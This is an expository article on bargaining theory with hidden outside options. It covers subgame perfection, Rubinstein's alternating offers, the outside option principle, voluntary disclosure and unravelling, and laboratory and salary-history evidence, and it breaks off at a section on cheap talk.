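# Bargaining with Private Outside Options: Signalling, Persistent Hidden Information and Equilibrium

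## Outside options, hidden types and the games that model them

Bargaining with private outside options is studied in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two parties can gain from a deal and must agree on how to divide the gain, which economists call the surplus. At least one of them also has an outside option, which is what it would get by ending the talks, such as a job with a rival employer, a sale to another buyer or a court judgment. The other party cannot see how much that option is worth. An employer who hears that a worker has another offer does not know how good the offer is, or whether it exists. The employer may pay too little and lose the worker when both would have done better if the worker had stayed, or pay more than was needed to keep the worker.

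Economists first studied bargaining in which nobody hides anything. For a long time they thought this problem had no definite answer, because the division seemed to depend on a vague "bargaining ability", as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein recount in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989). In 1950, John Nash proposed an answer. He took as given what each party would have without an agreement, the status quo, and selected the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over it. When the parties divide money and value each unit of it equally, this "Nash bargaining solution" gives each its status quo payoff plus half of whatever remains. The solution doesn't describe offers or refusals. To study how an outside option affects a deal, and later how a hidden one does, a model must include the haggling itself and specify who moves when.

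### Game trees and empty threats

A game tree is a diagram of the moves in a game, in order. It has positions where a player must choose, branches for the available moves, and a payoff for each player at the end of every path. In *Extensive games*, Osborne and Rubinstein draw a small tree about entry into a market. A challenger can stay out, which gives it 1 and the incumbent firm 5, or enter. If it enters, the incumbent either fights, which gives both 0, or cooperates, which gives each 2.

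A strategy is a plan that specifies one move for every position at which the player might have to choose, including positions that play never reaches. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing its strategy while the other's stays the same. The entry game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the challenger enters and the incumbent cooperates. In the other, the challenger stays out because the incumbent plans to fight, and the incumbent loses nothing by planning this because it never has to fight.

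Most people find the second equilibrium unconvincing. If the challenger did enter, the incumbent would be choosing between payoffs of 0 and 2, and would cooperate. Game theorists rule out such equilibria by looking at subgames. *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) defines a subgame as a part of the game that starts at a single position no player confuses with another and includes everything that can follow. A Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect if its strategies also form an equilibrium in every subgame. The part of the tree after entry is a subgame in which fighting is a mistake, so only the equilibrium with entry is subgame perfect.

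The incumbent might wish it could bind itself to fight. Rasmusen advises adding any such power to the game tree as an earlier move, "commit to fight", and then applying subgame perfection as before, so the modeller must specify who can commit to what. Bargainers often announce that an offer is final, and the same rule applies. Unless the tree contains a way to make the offer final, the other side can ignore the announcement and consider what the speaker would do after a refusal.

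### Alternating offers

Ariel Rubinstein applied this reasoning to haggling in 1982. Two parties divide a surplus, here 10. One proposes a division. The other either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-proposal one round later. They alternate in this way until one accepts, with no final round. A payoff received one round later is worth only a fraction δ (delta) of the same payoff now. Each party's δ, its discount factor, measures its patience.

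Suppose both have the same δ, and let x be what a party keeps when it is the one proposing. A party that refuses an offer becomes the proposer a round later and keeps x then, which is worth δx today. The proposer therefore has to offer δx and has no reason to offer more. The two shares add up to 10, so x + δx = 10, and

x = 10 / (1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9, the first proposer keeps 5.26 and the other party gets 4.74. With δ = 0.99, the shares are 5.03 and 4.97. As the parties become more patient or the rounds get shorter, the first proposer's advantage shrinks and both shares approach 5. The other party accepts the first offer, so nothing is lost to delay.

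This shows that the division is one equilibrium. Rubinstein proved that it is the only subgame perfect one, and a later argument by Avner Shaked and John Sutton, which Binmore and colleagues reproduce, makes the reason easy to see. Let M be the most, and m the least, that a proposer gets in any subgame perfect equilibrium. Refusing is worth at most δM to the other party, so it will accept anything above δM. The proposer therefore gets at least 10 − δM, which means m ≥ 10 − δM. Refusing is also worth at least δm, so no proposer can keep more than 10 − δm, and M ≤ 10 − δm. Substituting one inequality into the other gives m ≥ 10/(1 + δ) and M ≤ 10/(1 + δ). Since m cannot exceed M, both equal 10/(1 + δ).

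The more patient party gets a larger share. When rounds are very short, each party's share is proportional to the other's discount rate. If one discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and the other at 10, the first gets two thirds of the surplus, or about 6.67 out of 10.

The result depends on seemingly minor details, such as how finely money divides and what form the cost of delay takes. Binmore and colleagues point out that if a dollar divides only into whole cents and δ exceeds 0.99, every division is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium, because waiting a round costs less than the smallest possible concession. If each party pays a fixed sum per round of delay instead of losing a proportion of its payoff, the first proposer takes the whole surplus when its cost is lower than the other party's, and gets only an amount equal to the other party's cost when its own is higher.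 The analysis below assumes proportional losses and finely divisible money.

### Leaving the table and staying at it

Talks can fail because a party leaves for its best alternative, because an outside event breaks them off, or because they go on forever. Binmore and colleagues separate these cases because each affects the result differently. The most important distinction here is between an outside option, which a party gets only by ending the bargaining, and a disagreement payoff, which it gets while the bargaining continues without a deal.

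Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, uses a house sale to illustrate the difference between a disagreement payoff and an outside option. An owner who has not yet sold still lives in the house, and this benefit is a disagreement payoff because the owner receives it while the talks continue. Another buyer's offer is an outside option because the owner can accept it only by breaking off talks with the first buyer.

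A disagreement payoff raises its holder's share even when it is small, because it makes each round of waiting cheaper. In the limit of very patient parties it takes the place of the status quo in Nash's formula: an owner whose enjoyment of the house is worth 2 gets those 2 plus half of the remaining 8, or 6 in all. An outside option works in another way. Suppose that only one party, the holder, has an option, worth e, and that it may leave for e whenever it has just refused an offer. Write h for what the holder keeps when it proposes and p for what the other party keeps when it proposes. After refusing, the holder can have e at once or stay and propose, which is worth δh today, and the other party has to match the better of the two. The holder, facing a party with no option, need only leave it δp. So

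p = 10 − max(e, δh) and h = 10 − δp.

When δ = 0.9 and e = 2, staying is worth 4.74 to the holder and leaving is worth 2. Both equations are then the same as in the game without options, so the option changes nothing. The holder may threaten to leave, but the other party knows that the holder would lose by doing so. If e = 6 instead, leaving beats staying, so the other party has to offer 6, and p = 4. It need not offer more, because 6 already removes the holder's reason to leave, and refusing 6 to make a counter-proposal would bring the holder only 6.4 a round later, worth 5.76 today. If the holder speaks first, it gets 6.4, and the excess over 6 disappears as δ approaches 1. The option matters only when e exceeds 10δ/(1 + δ), which is 4.74 here and approaches 5 as δ approaches 1.

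This is the outside option principle, which Ken Binmore, Shaked and Sutton worked out in the 1980s. An option that is worth less than its holder would get anyway has no effect. An option worth more sets the holder's payoff equal to its own value, and the other party keeps the rest. If each party's option is worth more than its share of the deal would be, there is no agreement at all. For patient parties who divide 10, when one of them has a fallback and the other has nothing, the two kinds of fallback lead to these shares for the holder:

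| Value of the fallback | Holder's share if it is a disagreement payoff | Holder's share if it is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 |

Wickelgren argues that legal scholars have often used the middle column where the right-hand one applies. In one example, simplified from a 1962 Oklahoma case, a miner has promised to put back a farmer's topsoil, which would cost 30,000 dollars and is worth 8,000 to the farmer. If the court orders the miner to do the work, both can be better off if the miner pays the farmer instead. Splitting the gain of 22,000 equally would give the farmer 19,000. But the farmer gets nothing from the soil until it is back, and by then there is nothing left to bargain over, so the order is an outside option worth 8,000. The miner can offer 8,000 and wait, because the miner loses nothing by waiting and a refusal gives no reason to offer more. By contrast,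 a coal supplier with a court order that obliges a customer to go on buying keeps earning profits during the talks, so its order is a disagreement payoff and Nash's formula applies.

The principle also depends on when the holder can leave. In the version above, a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep it. Binmore and colleagues compare this with face-to-face trade. They report that Shaked found several equilibria when a party can leave immediately after the other side refuses its offer, as a dealer can on the telephone. In some of these equilibria "this is my last offer" is a credible threat and in others it is not. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) tested this difference in the laboratory. Theory predicts that a first proposer who can leave after a refusal has much more power and gets significantly more than one who cannot. Sloof's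 results agreed with this prediction once the analysis allowed for a sizeable group of subjects who disliked unequal outcomes.

The derivation above also assumes that the outside option has a fixed value, but often that value is itself the result of bargaining with somebody else. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can trade with either of two buyers and chooses which one to approach in each round. Everyone knows everyone's valuation. Suppose the good is worth 10 to one buyer and 6 to the other. By the principle, the seller should sell to the first buyer at a price of 6, the larger of half of 10 and the full 6 that the second buyer could pay. In the patient limit, this is the outcome if nobody's behaviour depends on earlier rounds. Without this restriction, subgame perfect equilibria exist for every price from 5 to 10. The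 low prices arise when the seller almost always returns to the same buyer after a failed negotiation, which weakens the competition between the two. The high prices depend on a threat of delay. The first buyer accepts a bad price because refusing would send the seller into a long and fruitless negotiation with the second. Abreu and Manea recover the principle by excluding both patterns. When the option has a fixed value, as a standing offer does, the derivation above holds without these exclusions.

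### The principle in the laboratory

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the two predictions in the table above on London School of Economics students with no earlier exposure to bargaining theory. The usual practice treats the outside option as a disagreement payoff in Nash's formula. Under the outside option principle, which comes from the strategic analysis, the option is irrelevant unless its holder would really go elsewhere. With the numbers used here, the holder of an option worth 2 gets 6 under the usual practice and 5 under the principle. If the option is worth 6, the predictions are 8 and 6. The principle did well compared with the usual practice, and Wickelgren's reading is that it predicted the outcomes much better.

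How strongly this supports strategic reasoning depends on the size of the option. When the option is small, the principle predicts an equal split, which people who merely like equal splits would also choose. Wickelgren uses this overlap to argue that a taste for fairness is no reason to return to Nash's formula, since the principle generally gives a more equal division than the formula does. Only large options, where the principle predicts a 6 to 4 split and fairness predicts 5 to 5, can distinguish the principle from fairness.

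A later and broader experiment gave the theory less support. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied the discount factor, the outside options, the chance that the talks would end, and who moved first, all in combination. The data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the outcomes were often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than they should have, and those with one appeared to expect this. Still, where the equilibrium predictions for two conditions differed, behaviour tended to differ in the same direction. The principle is therefore a better guide than splitting the difference to which way an outside option moves a deal, but a poor guide to exact amounts.

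### What changes when one side cannot see

All of this assumes that both parties know what the option is worth. Wickelgren notes that, in the topsoil case, a miner who did not know how much the farmer valued the soil might offer more than 8,000 to lower the risk that the farmer would refuse and insist on the work. Wolitzky (2024), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, gives two reasons why hidden values lead to refusals. The proposer may guess wrong and offer too little, or the receiver may refuse an acceptable offer in the hope that the proposer will infer from the refusal that a higher one is needed. Neither can happen in Rubinstein's game, where the first offer is always accepted. This is why hidden information is a leading explanation of strikes, lawsuits and other costly failures to agree.

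Game theorists represent a hidden fact in a game tree as the result of a chance move, an approach John Harsanyi proposed in the late 1960s. Chance first picks the informed party's type, meaning the private fact about it, which here is the value of its outside option. The informed party sees the result, while the uninformed party knows only the probabilities. When the uninformed party moves, it cannot tell which of several positions in the tree it is at. Such a group of positions is an information set, and a strategy has to prescribe the same move throughout the set. An information set with only one position is a singleton, and a player there knows exactly where it is in the tree.

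A small change to the entry game shows how hidden information can weaken subgame perfection. Let the challenger choose between staying out, entering with a small plant and entering with a large one, and let the incumbent see entry but not the size of the plant. Fighting still gives both firms 0. Cooperating gives 2 to each if the plant is small, and 3 to the challenger and 1 to the incumbent if it is large. After entry, the incumbent has an information set with two positions, and no subgame can start there because a subgame cannot begin in the middle of an information set or cut through one. The only subgame is the whole game, so subgame perfection adds nothing to Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium in which the challenger stays out and the incumbent plans to fight therefore counts as subgame perfect, even though the threat is empty. Rasmusen calls this the real defect of the concept, which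 allows too many equilibria once information is unequal.

The remedy is to specify the player's beliefs, which are the probabilities it assigns to the positions in its information set. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, every move is the best one available given the mover's beliefs. At any information set the strategies can reach, the player derives those beliefs from the strategies by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. In the changed entry game, fighting earns the incumbent 0 whichever plant the challenger has, and cooperating earns at least 1, so no belief makes fighting worthwhile and the threat to fight fails. In the equilibrium that remains, the challenger enters with the large plant, and the incumbent, certain that the plant is large, cooperates.

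Bayes' rule does not determine the belief after a move that no player makes under the strategies, and the definition leaves that belief open. Binmore and colleagues say this is why bargaining games with hidden information tend to have a great many equilibria. They use sequential equilibrium, a closely related concept that also leaves such beliefs open.

### One offer to a party of unknown type

The simplest bargaining game with a hidden outside option has a single offer. The uninformed party offers the informed party part of a surplus of 10 and keeps the rest if the informed party accepts. If the informed party refuses, it leaves and takes its outside option, which is worth 6 with probability q (the strong type) and 2 otherwise (the weak type). The uninformed party has no outside option, so it gets 0 if the informed party leaves. We make the usual assumption that a party accepts an offer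 equal to its outside option; without it, the proposer would have to offer slightly more.

The tree begins with the chance move. The uninformed party then chooses an offer at an information set with two positions, "the other is strong" and "the other is weak". It has observed nothing yet, so it assigns them probabilities q and 1 − q. The informed party moves last. It knows its type and sees the offer, so each of its decisions is at a singleton and starts a subgame, in which it accepts exactly when the offer is at least as large as its option. Nash equilibrium alone would also allow, for example, a weak type who plans to refuse anything below 6 and an uninformed party who therefore offers 6 whatever the value of q. Subgame perfection rules this out, because a weak type that refused an offer of 3 would be giving up 3 for 2.

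Only two offers are then worth considering. Both types accept an offer of 6, which leaves the uninformed party with 4 for certain. Only the weak type accepts an offer of 2, which leaves the uninformed party with 8 if accepted, or 8(1 − q) on average. An offer between 2 and 6 is also accepted only by the weak type but leaves the uninformed party with less, an offer above 6 gives away more than either type requires, and both types reject an offer below 2. The low offer is better when 8(1 − q) > 4, that is, when q is below 1/2.

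If q = 0.4, the low offer earns the uninformed party 4.8 on average and the high offer earns 4, so it offers 2. Weak types accept. Strong types, who make up 40 per cent of cases, leave with 6. They and the uninformed party could have shared 10, so each departure destroys 4, and the expected loss is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The uninformed party bears all of this loss. If it could see the type, it would offer 2 to the weak and 6 to the strong and earn 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4, which is 1.6 more than it earns without that information. The informed party receives exactly the value of its outside option in either case.

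| Probability of a strong type (q) | Earned by offering 2 | Earned by offering 6 | Best offer | Expected surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The loss grows as strong types become more common, up to the cut-off, and then disappears. Above the cut-off, the uninformed party pays everyone as if they were strong, and the weak type collects 6, 4 more than its outside option. When the uninformed party makes the low offer, it is screening, which means learning the type through an offer that one type accepts and the other refuses. Here it learns the type too late to use that knowledge, but a second offer after a refusal would change the calculation for both sides.

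When q is below 1/2, the weak type gets only 2, the value of its option. It would get 5 if patient parties alternated offers and the other side could see the option. The strong type gets 6 under either procedure. The option of 2 was irrelevant in Rubinstein's game, but here it determines the weak type's entire payoff because the weak type cannot make a counter-offer. Binmore and colleagues leave one-sided offers out of their survey because such offers give all the bargaining power to the party who makes them. Much of the work on hidden information uses them anyway, and Wolitzky explains why. If the informed party also made offers, each offer could signal its type, and there would be so many equilibria that the modeller would need extra rules to choose among them.

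The one-offer game is convenient, but it makes secrecy look more valuable than the patient alternating-offers game does. A weak type that passes for strong raises its payoff from 2 to 6 in the one-offer game, but would raise it only from 5 to 6 in the alternating-offers game.

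## Proving an outside option, and why its holder may stay silent

In the one-offer example, an informed party whose option is worth 6 had no way to prove it. In practice, it may hold a letter from a rival employer or a signed bid from another buyer. Verifiable disclosure means showing evidence that nobody can fake, so the holder chooses only whether to show it. Under certain conditions, such evidence ends the problem, because parties with strong options show it, the other side concludes that anyone who shows nothing has a weak option, and no deal fails for lack of information. These conditions often fail in bargaining.

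### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. They asked whether someone with private information, such as a seller who knows a product's quality, would reveal it without being required to.

A variant of the example shows how the argument works. Let the informed party's outside option be worth 2, 4 or 6, each equally likely, and let the uninformed party have no option. Instead of making offers, the two sides follow a fixed rule, Nash's formula with the options as the status quo. If the uninformed party cannot see the option, the rule uses its average value, given what the uninformed party knows. A party that proves an option worth e then gets

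e + (10 − e)/2 = 5 + e/2,

which is 8 for an option of 6, 7 for an option of 4 and 6 for an option of 2.

If nobody proves anything, the average option is 4, so everybody gets 7. A party with an option of 6 therefore proves it to get 8. The parties still silent have 2 or 4, an average of 3, so they get 6.5. A party with 4 then proves it to get 7. Only those with 2 remain silent, and they get 6, the same as they would get with proof. Economists call this unravelling, because the parties with the best options leave any silent group first. The uninformed party ends up knowing every type, although the weakest may never have proved anything.

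The argument requires that proof exists and costs nothing, and that the uninformed party knows everyone has it. The strongest members of any silent group must gain by disclosing their outside options. The uninformed party must interpret silence sceptically, and the informed party must expect this.

### When proof earns the strong nothing

In the one-offer game, a strong party that proves its outside option of 6 receives an offer of 6. If it stays silent, it also gets 6, either from an offer or by leaving, so it is indifferent between proving its option and hiding it. Full disclosure and full silence are therefore both equilibria, but they have different consequences for everyone else.

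| Probability of a strong type (q) | What strong types do | Strong type gets | Weak type gets | Uninformed party gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Stay silent | 6 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | Prove their option | 6 | 2 | 6.4 |
| 0.6 | Stay silent | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.6 | Prove their option | 6 | 2 | 5.6 |

With q = 0.4, proof would prevent the whole expected loss of 1.6, but the uninformed party would receive the entire gain. With q = 0.6, the parties always reach a deal, and the strong types' choice only decides whether each weak type gets 6 (if the strong types stay silent) or 2 (if they all prove their option). In other equilibria at q = 0.6, only some strong types prove their option. As long as no more than a third do so, strong types still make up at least half of the silent group, and offering 6 to that group remains a best choice.

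The uninformed party could try to break the strong party's indifference by promising 6.5 for proof of an option of 6. With q = 0.4, it would then earn 6.2 on average instead of 4.8. But the strong party knows that, unless the game includes a move that makes the promise binding, the uninformed party will offer only 6 once it has seen the proof.

Under the rule that splits the surplus above the options, the strong do want to disclose. With options of 2 and 6 and q = 0.4, the average option is 3.6, so a silent party gets 6.8, while one who proves an option of 6 gets 8. Proof creates no surplus here, because the parties would have agreed anyway, and the uninformed party averages 3.2 with or without it. The strong would therefore pay for proof that only moves money from the weak to themselves. In the one-offer game, they have no reason to pay for proof, even though it would save deals.

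*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives an example showing that bargaining power does not explain the difference, even though the uninformed party has all of it in the one-offer game. A random draw decides who makes the single offer, here with equal chances. If the informed party proposes, it demands the whole 10, whatever its type. If the other side proposes, it offers exactly 6 to a party that has proved an option of 6. A strong party with proof therefore averages 8, and a weak party whose type is known averages 6, the same amounts as under the splitting rule. Yet the strong party is again indifferent, because it also averages 8 if it stays silent, since it can reject a low offer and leave with 6. The strong want to prove their option only if silence would leave them with less than proof would. Silence does leave them with less under the splitting rule, because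 they then receive a share based on the average option. The outside option principle suggests that indifference is common, since patient bargainers with a visible option of 6 also get only 6.

Ali and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their model, the informed party can make any true statement about its type, from the exact value to something completely vague, and the other side then chooses an offer or some other action. They assume a continuity condition and that the informed party never strictly gains by revealing its type in full. They also assume that every statement is consistent with some "worst-case" type that nobody able to make the statement would want to be taken for. In the one-offer game, this is the type with the lowest outside option that fits the evidence. Under these assumptions, full revelation, partial revelation and complete concealment are all equilibria.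 More generally, if an outside body could bring about certain average payoffs by deciding in advance what the uninformed party learns, some equilibrium of voluntary disclosure gives the same payoffs, at least approximately.

Their construction divides the types into non-overlapping groups, and each type proves only which group it is in. If the uninformed party sees unexpected evidence, it assumes it faces the worst-case type and makes its offer accordingly, so no type gains by showing something else. Grossman and Milgrom reached the opposite conclusion because, in their settings, some member of every group strictly prefers to be identified.

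The theorem requires many types, each of low probability. With only two types, an outside body can do more than voluntary disclosure. Suppose q = 0.4 and a certifier gives one label to all strong parties and two thirds of the weak, and another label to the remaining weak parties. Strong and weak parties are then equally common under the first label, so the uninformed party is willing to offer 6 to everyone who carries it. No deal fails, and the informed side gains the full 1.6. Voluntary disclosure cannot achieve this, because no weak party would show evidence and get 2 when it could stay silent and get 6.

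*From Design to Disclosure* applies its analysis to insurance, among other settings. US law has barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results since 2008. Letting customers show these results could make them better or worse off, depending on which equilibrium follows.

### Evidence that leaves something hidden

Evidence often establishes only part of the fact. A letter may confirm that a rival has made a good offer without giving the figure. Suppose it proves only that the option is worth more than 5, and that 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are then equally likely. In the one-offer game, the uninformed party faces the same kind of choice as before:

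| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Uninformed party's average earnings | Expected surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 40% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 60% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 80% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The best offers are 7 and 8, which earn 1.2 each. Bargaining fails 60 per cent of the time after an offer of 7 and 40 per cent of the time after an offer of 8. Not every failure is wasteful, because a party with an option of 10 loses nothing by leaving. But a coarse proof reduces the original problem without removing it. It also benefits parties at the bottom of the range, since an offer of 8 gives a party with an option of 6 two more than it would get by leaving, whereas an exact proof would have given it nothing extra.

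An informed party that can choose how much to reveal may therefore want to reveal a little information. Suppose that those with 9 or 10 prove their exact value and the rest stay silent. The uninformed party now knows that a silent party has 6, 7 or 8. Offers of 7 and 8 again earn it the same amount, 2 on average. If it chooses the offer that saves more deals, it offers 8, and every silent party accepts. Those with 6 and 7 keep their gains, the uninformed party's average earnings rise from 1.2 to 1.4, and no surplus is lost.

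Glode, Opp and Zhang (2018), in *Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions*, prove a general version of this for a buyer who faces a seller's take-it-or-leave-it price. The buyer always does best by disclosing part of what it knows, and trade then happens whenever it is worthwhile. The buyer keeps some information private because that is its only source of profit, but it discloses enough to stop the seller from setting a price that drives some buyers away. Both sides do better than they would without any disclosure. In the first version, the buyer commits to a disclosure plan before learning its own value, but partial disclosure and efficient trade also hold when it decides afterwards, under two standard restrictions on equilibrium. They also explain why the earlier models unravelled. Milgrom's traders took the price as given, and in Grossman's model the informed party set it, so neither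 had to fear that the other side would use the information to set a tougher price. As a possible application, they mention rating agencies such as Moody's, which publish coarse grades when issuers pay for them and continuous scores when investors do.

In lawsuits, the outside option is a trial. Shavell (1989), in *Sharing of Information Prior to Settlement or Litigation*, studied plaintiffs who know better than the defendant what a court would award them. Plaintiffs whose expected award exceeds a threshold prove it and settle for more than they would have by staying silent, while the others say nothing and settle too. As in the pattern above, where only those with 9 or 10 come forward, disclosure stops partway down.

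### Proof that costs something

If a strong party is indifferent between proof and silence, any cost of proof makes it stay silent. The one-offer game then has no disclosure, and with q = 0.4 the 1.6 is lost even if proof would cost a hundredth of that. Under the splitting rule, if everyone were silent, a strong party would still pay up to 1.2 to prove its outside option.

Paul Pecorino and Mark Van Boening have tested these ideas in laboratory versions of pretrial bargaining, in which a plaintiff knows whether its case is strong. The simplest version of the arbitration experiment in *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) has almost the same structure as a lawsuit. Player A expects an award of 375 cents if its case is strong and 175 if it is weak. Failing to settle costs each side 75, so A's outside option is worth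 300 or 100. Player B knows only that a third of cases are strong. An offer of 100, which only a weak A accepts, costs B 217 on average, while an offer of 300, which either type accepts, costs B 300. B should therefore offer 100, and a third of the talks should fail. If a strong A proved its case, B would offer 300 and save 150, but A would get no more than it expects from arbitration.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Bargaining with Voluntary Transmission of Private Information* (Pecorino and Van Boening, 2004), disclosure was credible and free. Plaintiffs with strong cases tended to disclose, and significantly fewer of their negotiations ended in dispute. A strict reading of the one-offer game allows this but does not require it. The theory faces a sharper test when disclosure costs money and the defendant makes the offer. It predicts that no strong plaintiff will disclose, because the defendant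 will offer just enough to match a trial, which leaves the cost of disclosure uncovered. But in *Costly voluntary disclosure in a screening game* (Pecorino and Van Boening, 2015), 42 per cent of strong plaintiffs did disclose. They approximately broke even by doing so, which means defendants must have offered enough to cover the cost. Pecorino and Van Boening attribute these offers to a concern for fairness. In the example, people who see a proven 6 often offer somewhat more than 6, which is enough to make disclosure reasonable.

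The prediction reverses if the informed plaintiff makes the demand. A defendant who receives a high demand without proof must sometimes refuse it, or every weak plaintiff would make the same demand. Proof removes the need for these refusals, and the plaintiff keeps the gain because the plaintiff sets the price. (This requires that the plaintiff's hidden fact also determine what the defendant stands to lose in court, as it does in lawsuits but not in the running example.) The theory therefore predicts that all strong plaintiffs will pay to disclose and all weak ones will stay silent. Pecorino and Van Boening (2019), in *Costly Voluntary Disclosure in a Signaling Game*, found that 67 per cent of strong plaintiffs disclosed and 75 per cent of weak ones stayed silent. Strong plaintiffs who disclosed had a dispute rate 50 percentage points lower than strong plaintiffs who did not, and they earned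 more. Across the two experiments, disclosure rose from 42 to 67 per cent, much less than the predicted rise from none to all.

Proof can also reduce the value of the option. In final-offer arbitration, each side submits a proposal and the arbitrator must choose the one closer to their own preferred award. With the numbers from Dorobiala and colleagues, and leaving bluffs aside, a player B who does not know A's type submits about 117 cents, a compromise between what it would submit against each type. If A's case is strong, A submits 500 cents and the arbitrator picks B's proposal 23 per cent of the time, so A's award averages about 411 cents. If B knew that A's case was strong, it would submit 250 cents and win half the time, and A's award would average 375 cents. Proving the case early would therefore cost A about 36 cents in arbitration. This reason for secrecy disappears once both sides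 have submitted their proposals. Dorobiala and colleagues report that an earlier experiment, by Pecorino, Solomon and Van Boening, found more voluntary disclosure after the proposals than before.

### Proof that may not exist

A worker may have a firm offer from a rival but be unable to prove it because the rival made it by telephone. If the employer knows that this happens, it can't conclude from a worker's silence that the worker has no good offer. Ronald Dye introduced this obstacle to unravelling in a 1985 accounting paper on why firms may withhold news.

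If only half of all informed parties have proof in the splitting-rule example with options of 2 and 6 and q = 0.4, strong parties with proof show it and get 8. The silent are the strong without proof, who are 20 per cent of all informed parties, and the weak, who are 60 per cent. A quarter of the silent are therefore strong, so their average option is 3 and each gets 6.5. A weak party with proof would get only 6 by showing it, so it now strictly prefers to stay silent. With more types, only those with proof of a high option show it. *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (2024) applies the same reasoning to companies and adds shareholder lawsuits. Investors cannot tell whether a silent firm has received no news or is withholding some, and the damages a firm expects to pay affect what it discloses.

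In the one-offer game, bargaining can fail because only some strong parties have proof. When q = 0.6 and nobody has proof, the uninformed party offers 6 to everyone and every deal succeeds. If half of the strong parties have proof and use it, 30 per cent of all informed parties are strong and silent and 40 per cent are weak. Strong parties are then only three sevenths of the silent group, so the uninformed party offers that group 2. The strong parties without proof leave, and the expected loss rises from 0 to 1.2. The uninformed party's expected payoff rises from 4 to 4.4, but each weak party gets 4 less.

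### How people read silence

Unravelling also requires people to draw the right conclusion from silence. In the example with options of 2, 4 and 6, if the uninformed party draws no conclusion from silence and still assumes that a silent party's option is worth 4 on average, silent parties get 7. Those with 6 prove it, but unravelling stops there, because those with 4 gain nothing by proving theirs and those with 2 get 1 more than they would if their option were known.

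People seem to fall somewhere between this and full scepticism. In a simple game studied by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, one participant decided whether to disclose private information to another, who then chose how to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback, so senders benefited from withholding bad news. Chang, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining*, note that insufficient scepticism would also disrupt the different kind of unravelling that theory predicts over several rounds of bargaining with an outside option.

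People may also stay silent because seeing the reason to reveal takes many steps of reasoning. A party with an option of 4 has reason to prove it only after working out that those with 6 will prove theirs and that the other side will notice. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) ran a labour-market experiment in which workers could pay to reveal their productivity. Unravelling was frequent but rarer than predicted, and participants were more likely to follow the equilibrium when it involved concealing than when it involved revealing. Workers with low productivity, whose reasons to reveal depend on the most steps, were the most likely to conceal when the equilibrium was to reveal. This fits a model in which people reason only a few steps ahead.

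### Pay history in wage bargaining

Wage negotiations offer a way to test unravelling outside the laboratory. For someone with a job, current pay is a large part of the outside option, because a person who turns down a new job usually keeps the old one. Some American states and cities forbid employers to ask applicants what they earn, but applicants may still volunteer it. If unravelling holds, such a ban has little effect, because well-paid applicants will disclose their pay and employers will assume that those who stay silent earn little.

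Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2020), in *Do Workers Comply with Salary History Bans?*, asked Americans in the labour force whether they disclose their pay to prospective employers. A quarter always do, even if nobody asks, 17 per cent never do, and 58 per cent comply with the ban, disclosing only if asked. In a later survey of job searches, Cowgill, Agan and Gee (2024), in *The Gender Disclosure Gap*, found that 28 per cent of workers volunteered their pay even when a ban was in place. Men were more likely to do so, especially if they believed that other candidates were disclosing, as the unravelling argument predicts. Women reported stronger reasons not to disclose, many of them psychological or cultural, and more often held back even when others disclosed. Unravelling therefore occurs but is far from complete, since large groups of workers never volunteer their pay.

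Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2025) also studied the employers' side in *Salary History and Employer Demand*. They had hundreds of recruiters evaluate more than 2,000 job applications, and randomly varied whether the form asked about pay and what the candidate disclosed. When candidates disclosed higher pay, recruiters offered them higher salaries and thought they had better outside options. In an earlier version of the study, the economists report that recruiters treated past pay as a stronger signal of competing options than of quality. Recruiters thought candidates who did not disclose were of lower quality and in a weaker bargaining position, though they penalised women less than men for staying silent.

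These recruiters made higher offers to candidates who disclosed high pay but called fewer of them back, an effect that the one-offer game leaves out. An employer that faces a proven option of 6 can keep at most 4 of the 10, against 8 when the option is 2, and an employer with several applicants can pursue someone else. The reasons for disclosure change when the informed party still has to find a partner. Davis and Hyndman (2025), in *Bargaining with Voluntary Disclosure and Endogenous Matching*, show in theory that after two players are paired at random, low types should disclose more often than high types, to avoid disagreement. If players disclose before they choose partners, high types should, under some conditions, disclose more, because it wins them a better match. Their laboratory participants largely behaved this way.

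## Claims without proof: talk and delay

An informed party that cannot prove its outside option can still talk about it. Economists call a claim cheap talk when it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. In the one-offer example, the uninformed party should ignore such a claim.

### Why a bare claim fails

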